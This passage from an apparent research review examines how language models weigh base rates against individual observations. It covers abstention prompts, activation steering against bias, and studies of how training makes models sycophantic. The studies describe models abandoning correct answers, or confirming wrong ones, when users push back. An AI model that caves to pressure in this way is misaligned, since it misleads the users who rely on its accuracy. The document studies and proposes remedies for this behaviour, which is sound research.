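| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |

On average, the models abstained more often but did not get much better at recognising when they should. Appropriate abstention on the 300 questions rose from 32.8% to 66.9%, and abstention on the complete cases rose from 12.7% to 46.4%, so the gap stayed at about 20 points. The comparison is rough because different judges scored the two sets and the 300 questions also included some complete cases. GPT-5.5 did better than average, becoming less overconfident while losing almost no correct diagnoses.

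The prompt's most useful effect may have been to make models ask users for missing information, which they did in 63.8% of answers, up from 10.6%. But they identified the information that Afrasyab had removed in only 19.4%, up from 8.3%. If a user has a cough, the model needs to ask whether the cough cleared when they stopped taking the tablet, because a general request for more details may not reveal this.

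### Steering a model away from a bias

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers. Researchers run the model on prompts that encourage a bias and prompts that discourage it, average the difference in activity, and subtract a multiple of that average during later answers. *CogBias* reports that this reduced biased answers by 26 to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The biases fell into four groups, one of which includes base-rate neglect.

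The experiment's controls weaken this result. Changing the activity in a random direction also reduced bias, and the directions learned from the prompts did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. The steering may therefore have mostly disrupted the models' usual responses without improving their use of base rates. Steering Qwen against errors of judgment also lowered its scores on other tests by 19 points.

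Warnings in the prompt were no better for that group, lowering accuracy by 4.4 points. Similarly, explaining the identifiable victim effect to models did not make them give less to the named child.

### Training against sycophancy

Models seem to learn to give in to users' objections during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Versions saved before assistant training rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version saved afterward did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, although an objection should matter more when the model is already unsure.

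*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes sycophancy partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. If people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, the model learns to agree.

Training on only one kind of case can have the same effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses arithmetic problems in which the user always proposes the right answer and the model confirms it. Models trained on these problems learn to confirm wrong answers too.

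Training a model only on cases where the user is wrong can make it resist valid corrections. Ma and colleagues trained their four small models to keep right answers when a user pushed back. On fact-checking questions, this reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers by 33 points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected wrong answers when given good evidence by about 50 points. The trade-off did not appear on questions about obscure people and works, where the same training reduced giving in by 42 points and increased corrections by about 10. Training on a mix of cases where the user is wrong and cases where the user is right improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

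The trade-off may also depend on how much a model can write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when models can't finish their reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. When they can finish, the two are no longer linked, and self-correction is the larger effect. Objections can then do more good than harm. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and objections make it abandon 10% of its right answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers and gains 10.

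Prompts against sycophancy often fail to separate a user's beliefs from their observations. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses, for comparison, a prompt instructing the model to treat users' claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". This is good advice when a user says the tablet caused their cough, but less suitable when they say the cough stopped on Tuesday, which they are in the best position to know.

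Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, come closest to training a model to tell evidence from pressure. They created 800 sets of training cases, each with a question and two passages supporting opposite answers. In some versions, a user pressured the model by asserting one of the answers with one of three degrees of authority. The model earned more reward when its answer stayed close to the one it had given for the same passage without pressure. A model that kept repeating one answer would lose reward whenever the passage changed.

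This training made five models' answers depend less on pressure and more on evidence. On factual questions, pressure shifted Mistral 7B's answers less after training (the measure fell from 0.049 to 0.032), and its answers differed more between opposing passages (from 0.29 to 0.38). The same program scored the training and calculated these measures. On a separate test with forms of pressure absent from the training, sycophancy fell by up to 17 points.

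The method is limited for weighing testimony because it gives a claim of authority no weight, even though a doctor's opinion is some evidence when the other evidence is unclear. It also uses the model's own answer without pressure as the standard, so if that answer already gives a case report too much weight, the training will preserve the mistake.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written guidance sets similar goals. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated about their own confidence and accepts that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to change their position solely to agree with a user. A model that follows either document can still change its position when a user supplies evidence, but it has to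 judge for itself whether the user has supplied any.

### Training on pairs of cases

No published method appears to train a model to decide when an observation should outweigh a statistic. Training on pairs of cases that differ in one important respect could teach this.

| What stays the same | What changes | What should prevail |
|---|---|---|
| A user coughed on a tablet that gives 10% of patients a cough | The user asks how common the cough is, or what to expect from their own next tablet | The trial for the first question, the user's cough for the second |
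| A patient recovered after a new treatment | The disease usually clears by itself, or has killed nearly everyone who had it | Trial results if it usually clears, the recovery if it was almost always fatal |
| Three doctors each report a problem after a new drug | The problem is a headache, or a malformation normally seen in one baby in 10,000 | Trial results for the headache, the reports for the malformation |
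| A drug removed a patient's extra heartbeats | The patient asks whether it suppresses the beats, or whether it will help them live longer | The patient's recordings for the first question, a trial for the second |

Other pairs would change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as how upset the patient sounds or how often they repeat a belief. Without these pairs, a model could learn to change its answer whenever two cases look different.

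The reward should depend partly on the difference between the two answers. In the table's first row, the trial rate of 10% answers the question of how common the cough is. If that rate is worth one observation of the user, the formula from the first section puts the chance of a cough with their next tablet at (0.10 + 1)/2, or 55%. A model that always trusts the trial will say 10% both times, and one that always trusts the user will say 55% both times. Both miss the difference of 45 points, as does a model that splits the difference and says 32% both times. With p₁ and p₂ as the model's answers and q₁ and q₂ as the correct ones, a suitable reward is

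pair reward = 1 − [(p₂ − p₁) − (q₂ − q₁)]²

All three models score about 0.80, and a model that gives both correct answers scores 1. Trainers would still need to reward each answer separately, because a model that answered 40% and 85% would get the difference right even though both answers are wrong.

Pairs would also reduce the need for exact labels. Perhaps nobody knows whether the user's own risk is 40% or 70%, but it should clearly be well above 10%. In such cases, trainers could reward the model for putting the two answers in the right order with a reasonable gap between them.

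Some pairs should have a third version that leaves out the deciding fact. If the missing fact is whether the disease usually clears by itself, the model should look it up. If it is whether the cough returned when the user restarted the tablet, the model should ask the user. Training should reward a question about the missing fact rather than a general statement of uncertainty, because Afrasyab's models asked for more information far more often than they identified what was missing.

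Researchers could test a model on another subject to check that it had learned more than a few medical cues. Suppose a program has crashed three times on a user's computer but fails on only 1% of computers overall. The model should rely mainly on the crashes when the user asks whether the program will crash again for them, but give them little weight when the user asks whether to recommend it to a friend.
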